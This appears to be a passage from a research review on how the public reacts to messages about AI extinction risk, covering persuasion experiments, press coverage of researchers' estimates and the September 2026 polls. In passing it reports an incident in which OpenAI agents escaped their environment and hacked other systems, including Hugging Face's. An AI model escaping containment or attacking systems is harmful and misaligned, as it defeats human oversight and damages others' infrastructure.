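| Range alone | Readers differ over which values are likely (Dieckmann and colleagues) | Slightly less trust in the number (van der Bles and colleagues) | – |
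| Wide range compared with a narrow one | More people see it as less certain (Løhre and colleagues) | Seems to reflect less expertise (Løhre and colleagues) | – |
| Vague statement of uncertainty | Number seems much less certain (van der Bles and colleagues) | Less trust in the number and sometimes in the source | – |
| Probability words | Readers pull them towards 50%, but two matching forecasts can push readers further out | – | – |
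| Several numerical forecasts | Readers mostly average them (Strueder and Windschitl) | – | – |
| Graph of the distribution | Readers agree more on which values are likely (Dieckmann and colleagues) | Less trust among some women in small focus groups | – |
| Dot plot | – | – | – |
| Odds with examples, compared with percentages | People's own estimates are far lower | – | – |
| Consensus message | Small changes in personal belief | – | Little or no direct effect in the largest experiments |
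| Report that experts disagree | Slightly weaker belief in the disputed claim | No clear change on average | Lower in some experiments |
| Disagreement map | – | – | – |

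## Experiments with messages about AI catastrophe

Few researchers have tested messages about AI catastrophe itself, and most of their studies are small, informal or run by groups that campaign on the issue. People who read or hear a case for worrying about AI usually become somewhat more worried. Quoting AI researchers' median estimate of 5% may make people less worried, because many members of the public start with a higher estimate.

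### The AI Impacts poll

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young listed ten arguments that AI could destroy or disempower humanity, and polled Americans to see which persuaded them. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 people, 500 of them in the largest round. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and then estimated the probability again.

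Before reading anything, participants gave a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. In the largest round, 20% raised their estimates after reading, 15% lowered them and 65% repeated their first answer. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points, so a single short argument evidently has little effect on people's estimates.

Estimates tended to fall in the first round, when each argument came with counterarguments underneath. For example, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that humans dominate other animals because humans are smarter, and that AI will come to dominate humans for the same reason. A counterargument below it is that elephants are much smarter than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If people were equally likely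 to move either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. Grace and Young attribute the drop to the counterarguments, because estimates rose overall in later rounds without them.

Someone who reads an argument for worry with a rebuttal attached might sensibly become less worried if she had assumed that the case for AI risk was stronger. The counterarguments also came last, with no reply. A reader of the AI Impacts blog suggested adding a response to each one, which might cancel the effect. Grace and Young didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments or not, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed.

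### How noisy the answers were

As a control, some participants read an irrelevant argument. It had the same introduction as the others, about how advanced AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Although it should have come last on every measure, two of the real arguments did worse at raising people's estimates, and it was the third most "compelling" of the eleven.

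The second result may be less of a problem than it seems, because people may have rated the argument as a case that AI will contribute to music production. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that it is a pretty good argument for that. The effect on probabilities is harder to explain. Some individual answers were also puzzling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 26% to 0%.

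How people entered their answers also mattered. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers much more often, in both directions. This is probably because it's hard to hit the same point twice if you don't remember it, which means some of the apparent changes of mind were just imprecise clicking.

People who used buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates. Young suggests that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem more acceptable, much as a list of rare events may have done in the surveys that asked for odds. Buttons also distort the size of any change. AI Impacts counted each range as roughly its geometric mean, which makes 1–5% about 2% and 5–25% about 11%, so an estimate that rose from 4% to 6% would count as a nine-point increase. This coding may also partly explain the overall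 median of 11%.

The results are so noisy that differences between the arguments are only suggestive. Arguments about people misusing power or dangerous tools did best, along with one about change happening too fast for humans to control. Arguments about AI as a rival species or as a competent agent with the wrong goals came next.

### Why quoting 5% might lower people's estimates

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although Grace and Young observe that people constantly use it in public to justify worrying about extinction. Readers of both versions of the post suggested that this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. Someone who had just answered 20% would learn that experts were less worried than she was, and might lower her answer to match. One reader added that people's initial answers may have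 overstated their worry, since the world would probably look different if the typical person really believed there was a one in nine chance of extinction.

The 5% figure could outweigh the rest of the argument even if it influenced people's estimates only slightly. If everyone moved a tenth of the way from their own estimate towards 5%, the mean would fall by 1.9 points, from 24% to 22.1%. The average argument raised it by only 1.3 points.

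This explanation is plausible, but the poll can't prove it, because everyone who read the argument from expert opinion also saw the 5% figure. We can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of appealing to experts. Perhaps people don't trust these experts. A commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* thinks that AI researchers have a terrible forecasting record and that their predictions depend far too much on how a question is worded. Another reader, commenting to AI Impacts, noted that a 5% risk isn't an argument that catastrophe is *likely*. A participant could accept the argument and still give a low estimate.

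The result could also be luck. With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each argument, and only about 16 of them would have changed their answer. If all eleven arguments were equally persuasive, each would have a one in eleven chance of finishing last. The argument's wording is also uncertain, because a commenter quotes it as giving 5%, while the published version gives 0.4% to 5%.

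Grace and Young have made their data available, so an analyst could at least look for signs of the effect. If the 5% was responsible, answers should have moved toward it from both above and below. The fall should also be smaller among people who used buttons, since they started lower. The analyst would need to compare these changes with those for the other arguments, because people who give an unusually high answer tend to give a lower one next time, whatever they read in between.

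If the effect is real, a headline with the experts' median would calm some readers and alarm others, because most people would see a figure below their own estimate and a large minority would see one above it. Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys* puts the American public's median estimate of extinction from AI this century at 15% and its mean at 26%, but the most common estimate is around 1%.

People may become less concerned because they have learned something, rather than because they feel paralysed. But a reader who sees only the 2023 survey's median may think all researchers give estimates near 5%, and another accurate summary of the same survey might affect her differently. If people moved a tenth of the way towards the survey's mean of 16.2%, the average in the AI Impacts poll would fall by 0.8 points instead of 1.9. An editor who prints the median because it seems neutral may be lowering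 public concern.

### News items and a public event

Longer messages seem to change people's views more than AI Impacts' short arguments do. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of extinction risks, showed news articles or videos to 500 Americans and Dutch people, with 50 people for each item. Alexia Georgiadis found for the group that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023, the group's follow-up study, *AI X-risk in the News*, showed 350 Americans one of seven newer items. The average rise ranged from about 4 percentage points for a Fox News article to 11 for an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI.

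The group's results give mixed support to its conclusion that trusted outlets persuade people more. A Fox News video raised estimates by about as much as an article in *The Economist*, although far fewer viewers trusted the channel. Another *Time* essay was also among the messages with the weakest effects.

In March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, before an audience at Harvard. He had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares summarised the book's case for about 13 minutes, discussed it with Kestin for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

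| Study | People | Average estimate before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiadis, news articles and videos | 500 | 13.5% | +6.8 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, newer items | 350 | – | About +4 to +11 points, depending on the item |
| AI Impacts, largest round | 500 | 24% | +1.3 points |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 | 50.5% | +6 points |

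At the Harvard event, 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Newcomers to the arguments changed their views the most. Of the 15 who said they had previously heard "a little" about the arguments, nine became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none became more worried and two became less worried, though this group is too small to tell us much. The share of people who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%.

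Kestin had raised counterarguments throughout, for example that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience still became more worried on average, whereas most people who read counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll became less worried. One difference is that Soares was there to answer the objections. His audience had also chosen to come to a talk about human extinction, and most of them already thought it fairly likely.

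Neither the Harvard study nor the Existential Risk Observatory's study had a control group. People who hear a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone and then answer the same question again can easily guess how their answers are supposed to change. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, though they point out that the answers were anonymous. Their comparison also leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people in the audience. If the 40 who answered only the first survey didn't change their minds, the average rise including them would be about 4 points.

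### Fear and hope

Randomised experiments avoid this problem. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. It randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lost control of it. The fearful version covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

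The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated the risk of an existential catastrophe as "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful one, but the differences among the three were small enough to be chance. A summary posted below Johanna's account still says that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". Johanna more carefully explains that people found the hopeful article more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work. Both beliefs were correlated with support for regulation, as was feeling afraid. These correlations within the experiment have the same weakness as the mediation analyses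 of climate messages.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that frightening people about AI doesn't make them give up, at least in the few minutes after reading. Support for a pause rose most among the people who had read the most frightening text, and fatalists would presumably see little point in a pause. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles also said they were more likely to look for more information and to talk to others about the risks. Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The experiment also used only one article of each kind, so something other than an article's emotional tone could explain its effect.

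### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction from AI draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none.

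The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines thought those harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. Participants in every group of that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

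That is a good answer to the claim that readers can worry about only one thing at a time, but the critics' claim is broader. Editors have limited space and parliaments have limited time. They could devote it to extinction at the expense of biased hiring software even if no reader's opinions changed, and an experiment on readers can't test whether they do.

People rank AI extinction against other problems when a message prompts the comparison, as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement did by mentioning pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities estimated that 26% of Americans disagreed with the statement, then asked a new sample for their reasons. Of the 342 people in that sample who disagreed, 36% wrote that other priorities were more important, 23% that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22% that it wasn't a threat yet. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Younger people were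 much more likely than older people to cite other priorities (43% compared with 28%), and many respondents mentioned climate change.

Much of this opposition is to the comparison, so someone who rejects the statement may still want AI regulated. Disagreement among experts isn't one of the eight reasons the analysis lists. People may not have thought of it, since the statement doesn't mention it. The reasons people give can also be rationalisations of a view they hold for other reasons.

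### The case for talking about jobs and children instead

Some campaigners have concluded that they should stop leading with extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this case for the Seismic Foundation in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They write openly as advocates, assuming that the public needs mobilising and asking how to do it. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, and that worries about work or children don't have these disadvantages.

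To test this, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages from a pool of 18, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score of the six themes, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages, but it can't show whether any of them changes minds. Some message has to come last in a forced choice even if they all work, so the extinction messages could in principle have raised support for regulation by a lot and still have lost to the ones about jobs. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The focus groups also raise a doubt about the winning jobs messages, because people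 cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Communicators may have less need to choose between concrete harms and catastrophe than the paper suggests. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of liberals and conservatives, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first version supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company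 Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this made a sizable difference, and that risks people had dismissed as conjecture now seemed real.

Like the sceptical forecasters of 2023, these listeners wanted to see dangerous behaviour actually happen. As in the AI Impacts poll, citing authorities worked poorly. The script cited the executives' warnings rather than a 5% estimate, so a low number is unlikely to be the reason here, and distrust of the messengers seems more likely. But Engagious gives no sample size, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. It also found that people supported all six policies it described whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wants those policies may not need to convince people about extinction.

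### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to see the median, the range or the full distribution of AI researchers' estimates and then compared their reactions, and searches of preprints and the web found none. The two experiments on "socially good" AI did assign people a message about scientists' opinions, but the message was favourable. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered in June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) plan to tell some participants what economists believe about AI and the returns to owning capital, but the trial is about jobs and inequality rather than catastrophe.

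The closest experiment is a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. One reported that most AI researchers in a large survey gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or another catastrophic outcome, and named well-known people who had called for a pause. The others explained how AI might pursue goals too literally, compared humanity to a child hiring an adult to run a huge company, or told a story about gradually losing control. About 80% of participants said their text had made them more concerned about AI and more supportive of regulation.

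The story had the highest average scores and the explanation of literal goals the lowest, with the experts' views in between, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The study had no control group, and Wilson asked people directly how the text had changed their concern, which makes it easy to answer "more". A fifth of the participants were his friends and family.

Still, expert opinion did no worse than the other texts in Wilson's experiment, whereas it came last in the AI Impacts poll. We would expect roughly this difference if the 5% figure was the problem in the poll. Wilson didn't ask readers for a probability, so they had no stated estimate of their own to adjust to match the experts'. His text also gave the figure as a minimum ("at least"), which makes it sound larger. Only about 25 people read each text, so this is weak evidence at most.

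A proper trial would have to be much bigger. If the public's estimates vary about as much as researchers' did in 2023, with a standard deviation of 23 points, the trial would need around 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-point difference between two formats. It could use fewer people if it also asked everyone for an estimate beforehand. But people who have already given an estimate may just repeat it, as 65% of participants did in the largest round of the AI Impacts poll, and newspaper readers don't usually write down their own estimate before they see the experts'.

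## Press coverage and opinion polls on AI researchers' warnings

Without such a trial, the best remaining evidence is what news outlets have printed about researchers' estimates and what people have since told pollsters. The publication of the AI Impacts survey in January 2024 and the warnings of two Anthropic researchers in September 2026 are especially useful examples. Many readers saw a single percentage in both cases, although the survey gave journalists more than a thousand answers and the warnings gave them one man's opinion.

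### One survey, several stories

The January 2024 headlines said that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, which implied that they all agreed on the figure. Scientific American wrote that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. Both versions report the same median, but only the magazine's makes it clear that respondents gave different answers.

The magazine then spent most of its article on researchers who disliked the survey. Besides Dietterich and Mitchell, its reporter interviewed Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Others objected that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace replied that her colleagues' views on the risk vary more than people think.

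A reader would conclude that the profession is divided mainly over whether the survey was any good. The article doesn't give the range of answers, none of the critics in it offers an estimate, and the only person defending the survey is the one who ran it. The headline also says the survey "exaggerates" the risks, while the line below it says only that the survey may have been biased.

The worst way to report the result would be to say that 5% of researchers are worried, a misreading Grace had warned about the year before. A hurried editor could produce it by shortening "researchers see a 5% risk" to "5% of researchers see a risk". That would make a common opinion look like a fringe one, because the share of researchers who gave at least a 5% chance would look ten times smaller than it was.

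### How one researcher's estimate travelled

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, supported him and gave his own estimate of the risk: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

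Coxon was describing what a group of people believe, and a reporter could have checked his claim against surveys. The claim also covers people who think the risk is low, since anyone who puts it at 1% believes that AI "could" kill everyone. Hubinger gave only his own opinion and said so. His figure was a minimum, with no upper limit.

Those details changed the next day, when Scribner (2026) wrote in the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. That phrase is far weaker than what Hubinger wrote, since even a one-in-a-billion chance is non-zero. But "acknowledged" is stronger, because it implies that the claim is a fact rather than a guess.

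Geoffrey Hinton then backed the estimate, telling the BBC's *Newsnight* on September 9 that it was "not unreasonable". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His statement includes no percentage, and people might survive a loss of control, so he was supporting a somewhat different warning.

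These endorsements showed that Hubinger wasn't alone, but they added little evidence about the danger. In August, Hinton had already put the risk at 10–20% and told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Christiano had written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic. Readers might have counted three independent judgments, though the three researchers probably share many of the same reasons.

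Two weeks after the posts, Reuters used the figure as background in a story about an opinion poll, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The story reported Hubinger as saying that "there is" a more than 10% chance of such an event within a decade. It omitted his "I personally think" and included no other expert's estimate alongside his.

Shendruk (2026), who criticized the figure in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also altered it. She quoted Hubinger's post exactly but then described it as a prediction for 2030, although ten years from September 2026 ends in 2036. If the risk were spread evenly over that time, a 10% chance by 2036 would mean a 4% to 5% chance by the end of 2030, so the earlier deadline more than doubles the implied risk by then. She may have confused the deadline with Coxon's "end of the decade". She also changed "more than 10%" to "one in ten", which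 presents Hubinger's minimum as his best guess.

### Setting the figure beside other estimates

Scribner did give his readers other estimates, listing Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20%, Amodei at 10–25% and Hinton at 10–20%. He added that "doom" means extinction to some and the collapse of civilisation to others, that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and that today's systems can't yet cause humanity to lose control.

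This is much better than printing one number, but the list is lopsided. Every figure in it is at least 10%, twice the median in the 2023 survey. The only sceptic is Yann LeCun, who calls any estimate a wild guess and says doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. He gave no percentage, so a reader who skims for numbers will miss him. Any list of famous people's estimates is likely to have this problem, because researchers who think such numbers are meaningless don't give them.

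Scribner also included a chart of experts' estimates, based on work by Saeri and colleagues. Its highest bar shows a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but a catastrophe in that study can fall far short of extinction. The chart appears under the question of how AI would "kill us all", so some readers must have taken 21.5% as the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction.

### What the critics objected to

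Shendruk's main complaint is that Hubinger's number is "a hunch with a percent sign" rather than a statistic. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, whom she quotes, she thinks experts have no data or special knowledge to base such a guess on. When a famous researcher gives a probability, she writes, only his reputation supports it. In her view, averaging many such guesses doesn't help, because the average of baseless numbers is also baseless.

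She is right that a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement, but this applies equally to low estimates, so it can't show that the danger is small. She adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. That record offers little reassurance, because if one of those predictions had been correct, nobody would be left to record it.

Shendruk's article is also one of the more informative pieces about how far experts disagree. It charts the 2022 forecasting tournament group by group, and reports that in nearly every group the answers ran from 0% to about 75%, while the highest group median was 4.75%. Readers who had seen only "more than 10%" could learn from this that Hubinger is more worried than the typical forecaster in any of those groups. (She is wrong that no later survey matched the tournament's scale. Her article also cites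 the 2023 survey, which had far more respondents, though they spent minutes on it instead of months.)

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, Ball wrote that journalists had hardly examined where claims about AI catastrophe came from, and had assumed that the people who build the technology must know best. He pointed out that the claims were not new, since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the case in 2014. He thinks the industry has spent years teaching the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose creations are too powerful to understand, and that the proper reply is to challenge this story instead of arguing over probabilities.

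Ball is right that building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on civilisation. His explanation fits Coxon less well, because Coxon resigned and accused two of the leading companies of recklessness, which is unlikely to promote them. Readers can only use a claim's origin to judge how far to trust the person making it, so they would still need to hear the reasons for and against the claim. A reporter could have asked Hubinger what would lower his estimate and LeCun what would raise his, and printed both answers.

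### The polls that followed

Pollsters were asking Americans about AI within a week. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes an online poll that Public First ran for Politico. In it, 17% of respondents called the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% called it "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

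The first three groups add up to 63%, which both articles round up to "about two-thirds". Landymore's headline goes further, since the question was about the size of a risk and a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified. Respondents also answered in words, which are hard to compare with experts' percentages.

CBS News published its own poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on September 18. Its main finding was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents were hopeful about AI's contribution to science, though pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

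At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. AI researchers ranked their worries similarly in 2024.

Four of the September polls included a question about the pace of development:

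| Poll | Dates | Adults | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | September 13–15 | 2,064 | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce the risks; or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20 | 1,277 | Slowing development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 | Development is too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
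| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | – | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

The margins of error in the first three are between 2 and 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain differences this large. The polls probably differ because they offered different answer choices. Politico didn't offer slowing down as an option, so respondents who wanted it had to choose a pause, choose continued development or decline to answer. Quinnipiac offered it, and it was much more popular than stopping, which agrees with the CBS finding. The headline "half of Americans want to pause AI" would therefore be poorly supported.

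### Comparisons with earlier polls

Comparing polls with different questions can suggest a false trend. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Politico's figure of 48% is lower, but its question set a pause against the benefits of continuing, while the institute's included a condition for ending the pause. The difference therefore doesn't show that the September warnings made a pause less popular.

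Polls can even differ on which age group is more concerned. AIPI (2026), another advocacy group, found in June that 41% of voters under 35 were concerned about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the September AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of development than people over 60. It's more likely that the two polls measured different things than that young people became much more worried in three months.

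Polls that repeat a question word for word show less change in opinion. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little different from the 55% and 34% for March in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) trend table. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August. It called this a new high, but if the August sample was about as large, a difference of up to about 4 points could be chance.

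Unlike those two questions, one from YouGov is about extinction. It asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". In 2023, YouGov put it to 20,810 adults, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024, the share had fallen to 36% in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found it rising again, a year before Coxon resigned.

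YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If experts' warnings were the main cause of the rise, they should have had at least some effect on conservatives too, unless conservatives trust these experts less or heard others play down the danger.

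### Looking for paralysis

If the September news had left people unable to form a view, more of them should have declined to answer. The only before-and-after comparison is Quinnipiac's question about good and harm, and it shows no real change, with 13% giving no opinion in September and about 11% in March.

The rates in a single month vary far more than that, as the next table shows. It gives the share of people who chose none of the reported answers, some of whom may have picked a neutral option.

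| September 2026 question | Poll | Chose none of the reported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | AP-NORC | 1% |
| How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac | 2% |
| Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of other countries? | Reuters/Ipsos | 4% |
| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Politico | 15% |
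| Pause AI development or continue? | Politico | 21% |
| Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Reuters/Ipsos | 32% |
| Is AI having a positive or negative impact on society? | Reuters/Ipsos | 50% |

Of the same 1,277 people, 4% left one Reuters/Ipsos question unanswered and 50% left another unanswered, so a high non-response rate mostly reflects the question. Rating the size of the extinction risk is harder than saying how concerned one feels about it, which may be why Politico's rate was so much higher than Quinnipiac's. Interest in politics also seems to matter. On whether to pause, 14% of Kamala Harris's voters and 16% of Donald Trump's chose neither answer, compared with 21% of all adults, so people who had voted for neither candidate must have been less sure.

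Support for action was high. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% were opposed. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These answers suggest that the public isn't paralysed, but people can tell a pollster they favour safety without giving anything up. They would also object more to a particular law with stated costs than to a general standard.

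Other polling also suggests that people's views are moving apart. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But the parties differ more in how concerned they are than in whether they are concerned. Even among Trump voters, slightly more wanted to pause AI (44%) than to continue (40%), although Trump opposed a slowdown.

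Landymore describes the 17% who think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity as fatalistic. That may be right, but the published results don't show how many of them also think nothing can be done. Some could be the strongest supporters of a pause. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, is a clearer example of fatalism. He told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *The Terminator*, and that "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". No poll measured how many people feel the same way.

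Polls contain very little about behaviour, and the results here don't show whether anyone wrote to a representative or changed their vote. Of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for slower development. Worry doesn't seem to stop people using AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found in August, before the warnings, that 48% of daily users were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans.

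The bigger problem is that these polls may not describe people who heard experts disagree. Much of the September coverage showed researchers and company heads raising the alarm together. Politico's pollsters asked about the honesty of AI leaders who warn of extinction. About half of respondents thought the leaders meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. None of the published results compare people who knew that experts' estimates range from near zero to near certainty with people who didn't, so the polls can't show how that knowledge affects opinion.

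### Why the polls can't isolate the warnings

A poll respondent who said she was worried might have been thinking of Hubinger's 10%, of the summer's hack by escaped OpenAI agents, or of both. Both were in the news in the same few weeks, with new details of the hack still coming out in September. One newspaper that carried the Politico results placed a link to a story about those agents in the middle of the article. Quinnipiac introduced its poll by referring to warnings about "rogue AI agents".

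The people in the news also changed. Soon after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. Trump objected, citing competition with China. The midterm elections were weeks away, and data centres had become an issue in major races. In the AP-NORC poll, two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so some people who answered "too fast" may have been partly expressing disapproval of him.

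Attitudes toward AI had also been growing more negative already. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Gallup (2026) reported that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In the Rutgers survey, the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August, when 59% already wanted strict regulation. Pollsters would therefore have found some of the negative opinion they measured in September even if Coxon had kept his job.

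Comparing people who did and didn't follow the news wouldn't solve this, because people who follow AI news differ from others to begin with. In the YouGov survey from late 2024, 49% of respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents.

A poll that was already under way that week could provide better evidence. If its interviews began a few days before September 8 and ended a few days after, people who answered just before Coxon's post could serve as a rough control group for those who answered just after it. Little else would have changed between the two groups, as long as the interviews stopped before Amodei's essay appeared. Even then, the comparison would measure the effect of an alarming story about experts, and most respondents would not have seen a sceptic's estimate beside Hubinger's.
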